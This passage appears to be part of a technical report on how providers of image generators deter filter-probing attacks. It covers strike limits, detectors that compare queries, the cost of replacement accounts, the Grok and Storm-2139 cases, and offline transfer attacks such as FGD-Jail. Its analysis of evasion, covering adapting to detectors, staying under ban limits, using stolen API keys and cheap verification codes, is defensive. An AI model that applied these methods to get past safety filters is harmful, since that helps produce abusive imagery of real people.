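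Midjourney's *Community Guidelines* restrict what users can ask the image service for, limit each person to one account and, with rare exceptions, ban automation. Midjourney offers no general API, so an attacker's search program would have to operate the website or the chat platform Discord as if it were a person, which could itself get the account blocked. Moderators can warn users, give them a time-out or block them. Midjourney threatens stricter action against people who use its editing tool to sexualise real people, and gives no refund to anyone it suspends or bans for misusing the tool.

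A ban from a large company's image tool can extend to its other services. Microsoft's *Bing Image Creator and Bing Video Creator Terms of Use* require users to sign in. They allow Microsoft to suspend users for serious or repeated violations, potentially from all services covered by its general agreement, including email and file storage. Repeated attempts to produce prohibited content count as abuse even if none succeeds. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* similarly allows Google to restrict a repeat offender's use of generative AI, their Google account, or both. Google uses automated systems and human reviewers to find violations, which include attempts to get round safety protections. These penalties would deter someone using their main account, but an attacker with a new account has no old email or files to lose.

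According to OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?*, the company may warn users for forbidden content or for trying to bypass its filters. Further violations can lead to account restrictions or permanent deactivation.

Developers pose a harder problem, because thousands of people may use an app that sends all its requests through one OpenAI account. If one of them probes the filters, OpenAI can see only that the flagged queries came from the developer's organisation. It therefore asks developers to attach to each request a safety identifier, a code that stays the same for each user. The code can be a scrambled version of the user's email address, which lets OpenAI recognise repeat offenders without learning who they are.

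OpenAI can then block one identifier instead of the whole organisation, though it cannot currently reverse the block. It now accepts safety identifiers with image requests as well as text, but the only grounds it currently gives for restricting or blocking an identifier are risky or suspicious activity in biology and chemistry. Someone seeking sexual or violent images would still fall under the general rules on warnings and deactivation.

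OpenAI describes how it cuts off a whole organisation based on requests to its text model GPT-5. An organisation that repeatedly reaches a high risk level receives an error and a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days later, OpenAI ends the organisation's access to GPT-5. OpenAI also warns more generally that a whole organisation can lose access after repeated violations.

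OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recomm ​ends safety identifiers but does not require them, so they depend on the developer's cooperation. An identifier carries over between OpenAI's interfaces only if the developer sends the same code to each. An app that lets people try it without logging in can send a session code instead, and a user might get a new one by starting a new session. OpenAI asks developers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, and notes that requiring a credit card or identity card reduces the risk of misuse.

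### Why are the thresholds secret?

None of these services publishes how many violations lead to a ban. Debenedetti and colleagues write that security-critical platforms disclose little about their filters "for obvious reasons". In this case, the reason is that an attacker who knows the limit can stop just short of it. Some services may not have a single number to publish. Microsoft distinguishes serious violations from repeated ones, and Luma AI considers the nature of the content, so one extreme request might count for more than ten mild ones.

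Secrecy mainly hinders attackers who want to keep their accounts. If a provider closes accounts at the fifth strike, an attacker who knows this can safely earn four strikes on each account. If the provider instead draws a secret limit between three and seven for each account, only two strikes are safe. But an attacker who doesn't mind losing accounts still gets an average of five strikes from each. Such an attacker could also discover a fixed limit by losing one account and counting the refusals.

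How long a strike counts may matter as much as the limit. If strikes expired after 30 days, an attacker who knew the limit of five could send four flagged queries every 30 days and never lose the account. If they never expired, a regular customer could gradually accumulate enough false flags to be banned. None of the rules described here specifies how long a violation counts.

### Charging for blocked requests

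A provider can also raise the cost of a flagged query by charging for it. Runway charges the full price, as described earlier, while Black Forest Labs charges nothing. Vidu returns the credits, and so does the video company LTX, according to LTX's *Why was my generation blocked?*

xAI goes further than charging the normal price. According to xAI's *Key Information* (October 2026), customers still pay for generating a request that breaks the rules. In its Responses API, which can call the image generator as a tool, xAI also charges a fee of $0.05 for each violation that it catches before generation. A picture from its cheapest image model costs $0.02, so an early refusal can cost 2.5 times as much as a successful picture.

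Even so, a hundred such fees come to only $5. Fees this small would matter to an attacker who needed hundreds of thousands of queries, but not to one who needed 25.

xAI also shows how a rate limit can miss some queries. Requests sent through its batch service, which accepts image generation, do not count towards the usual limits, although most take up to 24 hours. Such a delay would cripple a search that needs each reply before choosing the next query. It would matter less to someone who had prepared a long list of candidates in advance.

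### A worked example

The cost formula needs a few more details before it gives a price in dollars. Let p be the price of a query, f any fee for a flagged one, S the number of strikes that closes an account, and A the price of a new account. The average cost of one successful picture is then:

cost = Q_total · p + Q_flagged · f + (Q_flagged / S) · A

If a new account takes D days to obtain and the attacker uses one account at a time, the average waiting time is:

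delay = (Q_flagged / S) · D

Suppose an attacker needs 25 queries for each picture and the service flags 20 of them. Each query costs $0.04, the lowest price for xAI's newer image model, and there is no fee for flagged queries. An account closes after five strikes. A replacement takes one day to obtain and costs $8, the monthly price of a paid X account that Fortune (2026) reported around the time X limited Grok's image generation to paying users. By comparison, Pixelcut's *AI Generation Policy & Suspensions* states that the image-editing company usually restores suspended access automatically after 24 hours, so an attacker there could wait a day instead of paying for a new account.

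The attacker uses up four accounts for each picture. The queries cost $1 and the accounts $32, so the total is $33, with a delay of four days. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Change | Accounts per picture | Cost per picture | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | $33.00 | 4 days |
| Each query costs $0.08 | 4 | $34.00 | 4 days |
| Each flagged query adds a $0.05 fee | 4 | $34.00 | 4 days |
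| 50 unflagged queries instead of 5 | 4 | $34.80 | 4 days |
| 3 of the 25 queries flagged | 0.6 | $5.80 | 0.6 days |
| Account closes after 10 strikes | 2 | $17.00 | 2 days |
| Account closes after 1 strike | 20 | $161.00 | 20 days |
| New account is free | 4 | $1.00 | 4 days |
| New account costs $20 | 4 | $81.00 | 4 days |
| New account takes a week | 4 | $33.00 | 28 days |

Accounts make up 97% of the original cost, so the price of pictures has little effect on the total. Doubling the number of flagged queries or the price of an account, or halving the strike limit, would roughly double the total. The provider sets the strike limit, but an attacker can reduce the number of flagged queries by choosing a better search method. The price of a replacement account depends on what the provider requires at sign-up and what accounts sell for elsewhere.

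If accounts are free, strikes only delay the attacker, and by less than the table suggests. Someone who opens four accounts in advance waits one day instead of four. Requiring payment does not necessarily prevent misuse either. Ashley St Clair, who had spoken out about Grok images targeting her, told Fortune that many of the accounts responsible already belonged to verified users.

In this example, each flagged query adds $1.60 in account costs, 40 times the price of a picture. Debenedetti and colleagues estimated this ratio at 1,000 to 10,000 for social networks, where users can post thousands of harmless pictures for free. An attacker on a paid image generator therefore has less reason to replace a few flagged queries with many unflagged ones.

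A rate limit would hardly slow this search. An account sends only about six queries before its fifth strike, so it never reaches a limit of 50 a day. If a picture takes 20 seconds to generate, all 25 queries take about eight minutes. To delay the attacker, the provider would have to allow fewer than six pictures a day per account, and a limit that low would affect ordinary customers long before it affected the attacker.

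### Short and long searches

The same prices affect other attacks very differently. TYPO's searches on GPT-Image-2 averaged at most 1.66 flags per request. With five strikes per account, an account would last about three requests, and each success would cost less than $3. The UK AI Security Institute needed about 660,000 queries to beat Anthropic's text classifier and paid about $330 for them. If the classifier had flagged half of those queries, and each account had cost $8 and closed after five strikes, the attack would have used 66,000 accounts and cost more than $500,000.

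A provider can therefore make strikes more effective by making the search longer, either with a more accurate filter or with less informative refusals. MIND needed more total queries when its feedback was cruder. If withholding information increases flagged queries by about as much, from 20 to 33, the cost of accounts in the worked example rises from $32 to about $53. The extra queries add only about 50 cents.

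How a service handles forbidden requests also affects how many strikes it can record. In OpenAI's September 2026 tests, Images 2.5 Sunburst blocked about 170 hostile sexual prompts for every unsafe sexual image it showed, but only about 26 hostile political prompts for every unsafe political image. With five strikes per account, someone sending similar prompts would use up about 34 accounts for each unsafe sexual image and about 5 for each political one.

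These ratios are very rough, since each may rest on a single unsafe image, but the reason for the difference would also apply to a real search. The generator returned a harmless picture for most of the political prompts, and those attempts lead to no strikes if the provider counts only blocked requests. The provider could record a strike for the prompt even when it delivers a harmless picture, but some users would then collect strikes without any sign that they had done something wrong.

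## Can a provider recognise a search from the pattern of queries?

A provider can often recognise a long search from the pattern of its queries, but a short search for a prompt can look much like an honest user's attempts to refine a picture. In stateful detection, the provider stores a compact description of each query, compares new queries with the stored ones, and acts when too many are close. This works because an attacker who learns from replies usually changes the query a little at a time, so many queries resemble earlier ones.

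Researchers developed most of these detectors to catch the pixel searches described earlier, in which an attacker tries to make a classifier mislabel a picture. A detector raises an alarm when it rates a query as suspiciously similar to earlier ones. An alarm differs from a flag because a query can resemble earlier ones without breaking any rule.

### Comparing queries within one account

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed the first detector of this kind. It works in four steps:

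1. A neural network called an encoder turns each picture into a code of 256 numbers, which the provider stores under the user's account.
2. When a new picture arrives, the detector finds the 50 stored codes closest to the new one and averages their distances from it.
3. If the average falls below a threshold, the detector raises an alarm.
4. The provider closes the account, either at once or after a few more queries, so that the attacker can't tell which query caused the ban.

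Comparing raw pixels would work badly, because shifting a photograph slightly changes most of them. The encoder therefore learns from pairs of pictures. Let e₁ and e₂ be the codes of two versions of the same picture, and e₃ and e₄ the codes of two different pictures. Training minimises:

loss = ‖e₁ − e₂‖² + max(0, m² − ‖e₃ − e₄‖²)

The first term reduces the distance between the codes of the two versions, and the second increases the distance between the codes of the different pictures until it is at least m.

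The researchers tested the detector on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs, with the threshold set so that 0.1% of ordinary pictures would raise an alarm. Two standard attacks still succeeded every time, but one raised an average of 288 alarms per success and the other 6,377. Both work out at one alarm per 51 queries, the detector's maximum rate, because it needs 50 earlier queries for comparison and starts afresh after each alarm. If every alarm cost the attacker an $8 account, as in the earlier worked example, the cheaper attack would cost about $2,300 per success.

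Chen, Carlini and Wagner then tried to beat their own detector by disguising each query, for example by changing its brightness. The most effective disguise came from a program they had trained to alter pictures without changing their labels. This attack succeeded 76% of the time, and the detector raised 97 alarms per success. A simpler detector that compared raw pixels raised only 12 alarms per success.

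### Comparing queries across all accounts

An attacker with several accounts can continue a search after each ban. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) therefore compares each query with earlier ones from every account, and rejects suspicious queries instead of banning users.

Blacklight rounds the pixel values, which removes tiny changes. It then cuts the picture into overlapping strips and turns each strip into a number, using a one-way function with a secret value. The top 50 numbers form the picture's fingerprint. If more than 25 of them match a stored fingerprint, Blacklight rejects the query. A small change to the picture affects only some strips, so most of the fingerprint usually stays the same. An attacker who doesn't know the secret value can't predict which strips will produce the fingerprint.

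The researchers ran five attacks on classifiers for handwritten digits, traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and Blacklight detected every attack. On average, it took 2 to 7 queries to detect four of them and 19 to 48 to detect the fifth, which starts from a different picture and approaches its target slowly. No attack succeeded within 100,000 queries, and fewer than 0.1% of ordinary pictures raised a false alarm.

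On CIFAR-10, the same attacks succeeded 78% to 100% of the time against the 2019 detector, which caught less than 2% of their queries. However, this comparison assumes that an attacker can continue after each alarm at no cost, while the 2019 detector relies on making the attacker pay for a new account.

When an alarm is false, a rejection also does less harm than a ban, because the user loses one query and keeps the account.

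### How attackers adapt

An attacker whose query is rejected learns that it was too close to an earlier one. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues used this information to adapt six attacks in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023). Their method, OARS, first sends test queries to estimate how much queries must differ to avoid rejection. It then makes the attack's queries just different enough and replaces any that the detector still rejects.

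The table shows how often the attacks succeeded against Blacklight.

| Pictures | Original attacks | Adapted attacks, from weakest to strongest |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 81% to 99% |
| ImageNet | 0% | 38% to 100% |
| Celebrity faces | 0% | 73% to 100% |

One adapted attack on CIFAR-10 needed about 1,540 queries, compared with about 900 without a detector. Even in the most expensive case, the extra queries would have cost about $18 at typical prices.

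Some of the improvement required no knowledge of the detector. The original attacks stopped at the first rejection. When one of them, SurFree, instead replaced each rejected query with another, its success rate against Blacklight rose from zero to between 71% and 93%.

Feng and colleagues also tried making Blacklight stricter. False alarms rose from 0.2% to 0.9% of ordinary pictures, but every adapted attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. When they combined Blacklight with PIHA, another fingerprint detector, the attacks succeeded 63% to 95% of the time.

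Newer attacks use far fewer queries, so the attackers did not need to evade the 2019 detector. An attack that sought a particular wrong label using only the classifier's decisions needed 21 accounts. SurFree, which accepts any wrong label, needed three. At $8 each, those accounts would cost $168 and $24.

An image service could make this kind of adaptation harder with opaque refusals. If it gave the same reply to a forbidden request and one too similar to earlier requests, the attacker wouldn't know whether to change the content or only vary the wording more. The attacker could test for a similarity check by repeating a harmless prompt, but a service that rejected harmless repeats would soon annoy its customers.

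### The trade-off with false alarms

Any detector based on similarity has to balance missed attacks against false alarms. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) shows why with a simplified model.

In its simplest form, a single number represents each picture, and the detector rounds it to the nearest whole number. Two queries that round to the same number raise an alarm. Honest pictures lie near different whole numbers, while the attacker repeatedly adds random noise to one picture. Let f be the false-alarm rate and e the chance that the noise exceeds half a unit in either direction. Then:

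share of attack queries detected ≤ 1 − e(1 − f)

If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, e is about 32%, and a detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% can catch at most 68% of the attack queries. Accepting false alarms on 10% of honest pictures raises this limit only to 71%. If the attacker doubles the standard deviation to 1, the limit at the 0.1% false-alarm rate drops to 38%.

In the general version, the ceiling on detection depends on the ratio M/β, where M is the average distance between honest queries and β measures how far apart the attacker's queries are. Detection can work well when honest queries are far apart and attack queries are close together. Hooda and colleagues tested Blacklight and PIHA on two large image datasets and found that catching more attack queries always meant more false alarms.

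With wider spacing, the attacker also makes less progress at each step, because the replies give a poorer estimate of which way to change the picture.

This theory is discouraging for providers of image generators, because M may be small. A user who wants a castle-shaped birthday cake might ask for taller towers, then pink icing, then fewer candles, and these prompts could be as close together as an attacker's.

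### Looking at the whole sequence

A detector can check whether a group of queries looks like a search, rather than whether two queries are too similar. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) links each query to the most similar earlier one if their similarity passes a low minimum. Linked queries form a group, and the group's score is the sum of the similarities along its links.

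Suppose an attacker sends 30 queries, each with a similarity of only 0.3 to its closest predecessor. Blacklight would miss all of them because it requires a similarity above 0.5, but adding up the similarities of the group's 29 links gives a score of 8.7. Two nearly identical legitimate pictures with a similarity of 0.9 would trigger Blacklight, but their group would score only 0.9.

The detector picks out groups with unusually high scores, and a second program examines the pattern of queries in each. Attackers tend to try many variants of one picture, move a step away from it, and try many more. Honest users' queries rarely form this pattern.

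Attacks that used OARS succeeded 4.1% of the time on average against the new detector, compared with 77.6% against Blacklight. The new detector caught attacks after about 20 queries on average. It did worst against two attacks on CIFAR-10, which succeeded 18% and 20% of the time because they sometimes needed no more than ten queries. The 4.1% average may also be optimistic. OARS could see and react to each of the new detector's decisions, but its designers built it to beat detectors that compare individual queries. An attacker who tried to imitate the groups that honest users form might do better.

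Li, Zhang and colleagues also tested harmless queries that closely resemble one another. They treated each frame from 100 videos of people's faces as a separate query. Blacklight wrongly flagged 31.7% of the frames, while the new detector wrongly flagged 0.23%.

Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, separate attacks from harmless look-alikes by grouping similar queries and then examining how the classifier's scores change over time. An attacker chooses each query in response to earlier replies, so the scores tend to drift. Frames from a fixed security camera also resemble each other, but their scores vary without a trend.

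The detector looks for this drift with the Ljung–Box test, a standard check for whether successive measurements are related. If n is the number of queries and r is the correlation between each score and the next, the simplest version calculates:

Q = n(n + 2)r²/(n − 1)

With 15 queries and a correlation of 0.6, Q is about 6.6. Unrelated scores would produce a value that high about 1% of the time, below the researchers' limit of 2.5%, so the detector would raise an alarm. With a correlation of 0.3, Q is about 1.6. Unrelated scores would produce a value that high 20% of the time, so the detector would not raise an alarm. The real test covers several time gaps at once.

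Lee and colleagues tested their detector on 200 sequences of similar, harmless images, half from cameras and half made by adding random noise to a picture. It raised no false alarms. In a harder test, they hid 50 attack queries among thousands of harmless pictures, and the detector caught at least 98% of the attack queries. On ImageNet, an average of 6% of the queries it flagged were harmless, compared with 42% for Blacklight on its default settings.

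### Do these results apply to image generators?

The results apply most directly to uploaded pictures. An attacker who makes tiny changes to a photograph to get it past the input check sends the same kind of queries as those in these experiments. An honest user may upload one photograph many times with different editing instructions, but the file usually stays the same, so the provider could ignore exact copies and look for copies with small, unexplained differences.

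For prompts, the number of queries is a problem. The table shows how soon each detector can respond and how it handled harmless look-alikes.

| Detector | Earliest possible alarm | False alarms on harmless look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, Carlini and Wagner | 51st query | – |
| Blacklight | 2nd query | 31.7% of video frames |
| Li, Zhang and colleagues | 16th related query | 0.23% of video frames |
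| Lee and colleagues | 15th related query | None of 200 sequences |

The prompt searches described earlier were much shorter than most pixel attacks, and TYPO averaged only 2.6 queries. The detectors that handled look-alikes well would usually respond too late to stop TYPO. Blacklight could respond in time, but it has the most trouble with look-alikes from honest users, and it becomes less reliable when there are few queries. When Li, Shan and colleagues thinned recorded attacks to ten queries each, Blacklight detected between 31% and 100% of them, depending on the attack.

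A provider would also need a way to compare prompts. Feng and colleagues tested an attack that swapped words in a film review for synonyms until a classifier misjudged the review. The attack always succeeded without a detector but never against a text version of Blacklight. After the researchers adapted it, it succeeded with 78% of the reviews, changing an average of 20% of the words. The test used only 100 reviews, and the attacker wanted to change a label, not to obtain a picture.

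Attacks led by language models can change far more than 20% of the words. MJA, for example, prepares 49 metaphorical descriptions of the same scene. A detector that compares wording might find little in common between them, so the provider would need an encoder that compares meanings. The provider could also compare the pictures, including those that the image checker withheld. These should become more alike as the search progresses, because the search succeeds only if a picture shows what the attacker wanted.

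Honest users' pictures also become more alike as they refine them. Video frames are an imperfect substitute for these pictures because nobody chooses each frame in response to the last. When a person chooses each prompt in response to the last picture, the safety filter's scores may drift. Someone working on a battle scene might add smoke, then wreckage, then wounded soldiers, and the violence score would rise with each prompt.

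Score drift would still help clear many users. The cake prompts would all score close to zero for every forbidden category, however many the user sent. A provider can use these scores internally without showing them to anyone. But the nurse whose wound diagram the filter wrongly blocked would produce the same pattern as an attacker, because her violence score would fall each time she softened the wording.

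### Combining similarity with flags

Similarity is stronger evidence when the service has also flagged several of the similar prompts. Suppose that one session in 1,000 is a search for a forbidden picture. A detector that looks only for ten similar prompts might catch 90% of these searches but also raise alarms on 30% of honest sessions, so only 0.3% of its alarms would be correct.

Suppose the detector also requires five of the ten prompts to be flagged. It might then catch only 60% of the searches, but raise alarms on just 0.05% of honest sessions. About 55% of its alarms would be correct. A list of these alarms would be useful to a human reviewer, but banning everyone on it would punish almost as many innocent users as attackers.

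Honest sessions would end up on that list because whatever caused the first false flag often remains in the next request. If false flags hit one query in 10,000 independently, an honest session would almost never get five in ten queries. The Google AI Studio user whose photographs of clothes kept triggering blocks would have looked to the provider like someone on a determined search.

Counting strikes alone makes this worse, because five false flags on one request count as five violations. A detector that groups similar queries could treat them as a single disputed request and send the whole sequence to a reviewer, who could judge what the user was trying to make. The reviewer would clear a user who wanted flat photographs of clothes, but not one who kept submitting disguised descriptions of the same forbidden scene.

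The provider could also, without acting against the account, apply a stricter image checker to prompts that closely resemble several flagged ones. The cake user would notice nothing, and an attacker would find it harder to get the last variant through. But the nurse would face a stricter check when she needed a more lenient one.

### Storage and privacy

Storing query histories costs little. Chen, Carlini and Wagner's method stores a 512-byte code for each query, while Blacklight stores fingerprints that take up about 2 gigabytes per million queries. If each of OpenAI's 4 billion weekly images took one query, a week's history would fill about 2 terabytes with the codes or 8 with the fingerprints. Storing it would cost roughly $50 or $210 a month at the 2019 cloud price that Chen, Carlini and Wagner quote.

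Searching the history takes more work, but the delay can be small. The detector of Li, Zhang and colleagues took less than 15 milliseconds per query on average, which is negligible next to the time it takes to generate an image. It keeps the 20 most suspicious groups in memory and moves the rest to disk. But the researchers tested it on far smaller histories than a week of OpenAI's traffic.

Privacy is a harder problem, since prompts can contain names, medical details or sexual interests. Chen, Carlini and Wagner store codes instead of pictures partly because keeping users' queries longer than necessary creates a privacy risk. Codes reduce that risk but don't remove it, because anyone who obtained both the codes and the encoder could encode a guess, such as a picture of a particular person, and look for users whose codes were close to it. Blacklight's fingerprints reveal less, because they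 match only nearly identical pictures and depend on a secret that the provider can replace. But matching so narrowly also makes them less suited to recognising two differently worded requests for the same scene.

Deleting query histories quickly protects users but helps patient attackers. Blacklight suggests clearing them about once a day, and calculates that an attacker who stopped at each rejection and waited for the next reset would need about three years to complete even the fastest attack it tested on CIFAR-10. A search for a prompt takes far fewer queries. If a detector needed 15 related queries and its history was cleared every night, an attacker could send 14 a day and finish a 25-query search on the second day.

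A provider could keep a longer history for fewer people by storing nothing until it flags a query, then keeping that account's prompts for, say, 30 days. Users who are never flagged would leave no history. The detector would miss the harmless-looking prompts before the first flag, but it would still have the part of the search in which the attacker was learning from refusals.

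## Can attackers replace banned accounts or do without feedback?

Attackers can often replace banned accounts and do without feedback. Vendors sell phone verification for many large platforms for less than a dollar, and a well-prepared prompt may pass on the first try. Bans and opaque refusals still hinder people who have to search for a working prompt, and a provider can force more people to search by quickly blocking prompts that others have found.

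### The price of a new account

Many services text a code to a phone before opening an account, to tie each account to a real number. Vendors get around this check by using thousands of SIM cards or virtual numbers to receive codes, which they pass to buyers. One SIM card can verify accounts on hundreds of platforms, which keeps the price down.

The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks the daily price of this service in 197 countries and on more than 500 platforms, according to *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025). The table gives average prices for the year to July 2025, taken from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The last column applies these prices to the earlier worked example, where an attacker used up four $8 accounts per picture.

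| Country of the phone number | Average price of a code | Four accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $19.72 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $12.96 |
| United States | $0.26 | $1.04 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $0.40 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $0.32 |

Prices also vary by platform, with worldwide averages of 10 cents for X and Instagram, 12 cents for Amazon and $1.02 for WhatsApp. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, calls the costs "absolutely trivial" in The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025). These figures don't cover image generators, whose sign-up checks may be stricter or looser.

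A cheap verification code does not always work. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and over 90% with another. Much of the difference came from the type of number. Virtual numbers often carry data showing that they belong to a business phone service, and many platforms now reject them. A number on a physical SIM card from an ordinary phone company is much harder to tell from a normal customer's.

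If each registration attempt costs v and succeeds with probability s, and the vendor charges for failures, a working account costs v/s on average. At 26 cents per attempt, that is $1.24 with a 21% success rate and 29 cents with a 90% rate. Some platforms also ban the internet address used for a failed registration, so the attacker needs a new connection too.

The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and rules that require photo identification. An image service that accepts foreign numbers gains little from such rules, because an attacker in Tokyo can sign up with a British number for 10 cents.

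Cheap accounts matter most in long attacks. At 26 cents each, the 66,000 accounts estimated earlier for the attack on Anthropic's text classifier would cost about $17,000 instead of more than $500,000. Vendors hold millions of codes for US and British numbers, so they might supply that many. But the provider would have a good chance of noticing tens of thousands of related sign-ups.

A provider can also take legal action against account sellers. Microsoft had been suspending fraudulent accounts sold by a group called Storm-1152, but the group kept opening new ones. In December 2023, Microsoft took legal action to seize the group's websites. Sign-up traffic then fell by about 60%, which closely matched the share of sign-ups that Microsoft and its partners had identified as abusive.

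### What payment adds

Requiring payment makes accounts more expensive and may give the provider the user's name. The social network X introduced a payment requirement in January 2026, after users had flooded its chatbot Grok with requests to undress women and children in photographs. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images that Grok posted between December 31 and January 8, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before the surge. They estimate that at least 1.8 million of these 4.4 million were sexualised images of women.

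These users did not have to probe a filter, because simple requests worked. The case therefore tests whether payment deters casual misuse, and is weaker evidence about people who are willing to search for prompts that get past a filter.

On January 8, X limited Grok's image creation to paying users. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that the aim was to stop anonymous users from abusing the tool, and ForkLog adds that xAI hoped to hold abusers accountable. Payment details might help to identify them. But Henry Ajder, a UK-based deepfakes expert, told Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*, that people can easily give false details or use temporary payment methods. He also objected that identification comes only after someone has made the picture.

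Conger and colleagues report that the number of images fell significantly. On January 9, a public feed of Grok's pictures contained far fewer "undressing" images, but paying users could still make them, according to WIRED's *X Didn’t Fix Grok's ‘Undressing’ Problem*. Paul Bouchaud of AI Forensics, a Paris non-profit, told WIRED that the prompts and results were the same as before, but there were fewer of them.

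The restriction also had gaps. 404 Media's early report *Masterful Gambit* described the paywall as leaky. The Washington Times (2026) found that on January 15 free users could still edit pictures by opening them and using the edit button. Grok's separate app and website continued to produce sexual images.

On January 14, X announced technical limits on images of real people in revealing clothing, including for paying users. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) gives some evidence of which measure had more effect. About half of the images in its sample showed people in minimal clothing in late December, but by January 13 and 14 the share was below 10%.

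A paywall that kept out all kinds of users equally would reduce the number of images but leave that share unchanged. The fall in the share therefore points to new content filters, as AI Forensics also concludes. The paywall may have contributed if free users made more of these requests than paying users.

### When the account belongs to someone else

Some providers check who their customers are before giving them access. On Azure, Microsoft requires a name, location and contact details, and decides who is eligible to use OpenAI's models there. A group Microsoft calls Storm-2139 avoided these checks by using the accounts of customers who had already passed them.

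In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using its customers' API keys to make forbidden images. An API key is a long random code that works like a password for software. In Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the company alleges that a group stole the keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, and generated thousands of harmful images. Some were sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

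According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), members of the group collected exposed credentials from public sources. Developers can accidentally expose a key by leaving it in code they publish. Microsoft does not know how the group obtained every key.

In Storm-2139, some members wrote the tools and others supplied them, often at several levels of service and price, to users who made the pictures. A user typed a prompt into a simple program, which sent it to an intermediary server. The server forwarded the request to Azure with a stolen key and returned the picture.

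The program also reported when Azure had rejected a prompt, and the server recorded the results of any filtering. Microsoft alleges that these features helped the group find ways around the company's safeguards. The group could therefore collect decision feedback while putting other people's accounts at risk of being banned.

Microsoft revoked the group's access and strengthened its own security, according to teiss' *Microsoft sues cybercriminals for breaching Azure OpenAI platform*. In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia, and the court let the company seize a website the group relied on. After the filings became public in January 2025, members speculated about each other's identities, and several suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame others.

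In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations.

A ban would have punished the customer whose key was stolen, rather than the attacker. Azure monitors how often and how seriously a customer's prompts and images break the rules. Microsoft employees may review the flagged material, and the company then emails the customer and usually gives them a chance to explain. Microsoft can end the customer's access for repeated or severe abuse. A suspension could shut down the victim's own products while the attacker switched to another key.

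The warning can still help because it reaches someone who knows they did not make the requests. Cancelling the stolen key cuts off the thief without closing the account. Microsoft advises customers to replace their keys regularly or, preferably, to use a sign-in system that does not depend on a fixed key.

The intermediary server also complicates detection because it could send requests through a list of Azure addresses, so one person's search might be spread over several customers' accounts. A detector that compares queries only within an account would then have only a few queries from each search, mixed with other people's requests. Comparing queries across accounts, as Blacklight does, would avoid this.

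### Prompts prepared without any feedback

A transfer attack makes account bans less important because the attacker searches for working prompts on another system. In August 2026, Li and colleagues tested an extreme version that sends no queries to the target while preparing the prompts. Their attack, FGD-Jail, exploits differences in how a filter and a generator process the same words. Some wordings lower the filter's estimate of the risk but still lead the generator to draw the forbidden picture.

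The attacker searches for such wordings on their own computer. Two freely available filters of different types stand in for the target's unknown filter, and CLIP estimates whether each wording keeps the original meaning. The program starts with a group of 20 candidates and improves it over as many as 50 rounds, so it can assess about 1,000 candidates without sending the provider anything that could count as a strike.

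The researchers tested 150 forbidden prompts on six systems, each pairing one of two prompt filters with one of three versions of Stable Diffusion. They generated four images per prompt and counted a success if a detector flagged at least one as unsafe. They also tested a smaller set of prompts on OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. Each cell in the table gives the success rates under the two detectors, MHSC and Q16.

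| Attack | Average over the six systems | GPT-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|
| FGD-Jail | 29.2% / 33.3% | 26.7% / 40.0% |
| PGJ, which also uses no queries | 21.2% / 21.3% | 20.0% / 22.2% |
| SneakyPrompt | 10.9% / 12.9% | 11.1% / 33.3% |

SneakyPrompt normally learns from the service it attacks. Here it learned from an old version of Stable Diffusion with a different filter, and the researchers then sent the finished prompts to the targets. Its low figures therefore do not show that an attacker does better without feedback. All three attacks in the comparison were transfer attacks, and the results suggest that prompts tuned to one system often fail on another.

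The six test systems also had no image checker to block finished pictures. The detectors served only to count successes, so a service that checked its pictures with the same detector would have blocked every picture it counted.

A different checker would miss some images. With one picture per prompt, FGD-Jail succeeded 23.6% or 26.0% of the time, depending on the detector. In the April test, OpenAI's image layer caught 129 of the 156 images that got past the prompt layer. A checker that effective would cut FGD-Jail's success rate to between 4% and 5%.

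With one picture per prompt, FGD-Jail succeeded 22.2% of the time against GPT-Image-2, a commercial service with its own checks. Some of the pictures counted as successes may have been ones that OpenAI allows but the detectors classify as unsafe. The sample was also small, since the percentages are consistent with a set of 45 prompts.

Strikes for refused prompts would hardly have slowed FGD-Jail. GPT-Image-2 returned pictures for 93.3% of the attack's prompts, so only about one in 15 could have led to a strike. With a limit of five strikes, an account would last for about 75 prompts and produce about 17 pictures that the detectors flag as unsafe.

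This stealth makes the attack less reliable. About two-thirds of the intended pictures never appeared, and an attacker who wanted one of them would have to give up or start probing the service.

Keeping the filter secret also helps the provider. When the researchers prepared prompts using only the stand-in of the older classifier type, 80% got past a target filter of that type but only 10.7% got past one based on a language model. When they used both stand-ins, 75.3% got past the older type and 49.3% got past the language model. An attacker who doesn't know the filter's type has to prepare for both instead of concentrating on one.

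### Rewording by hand

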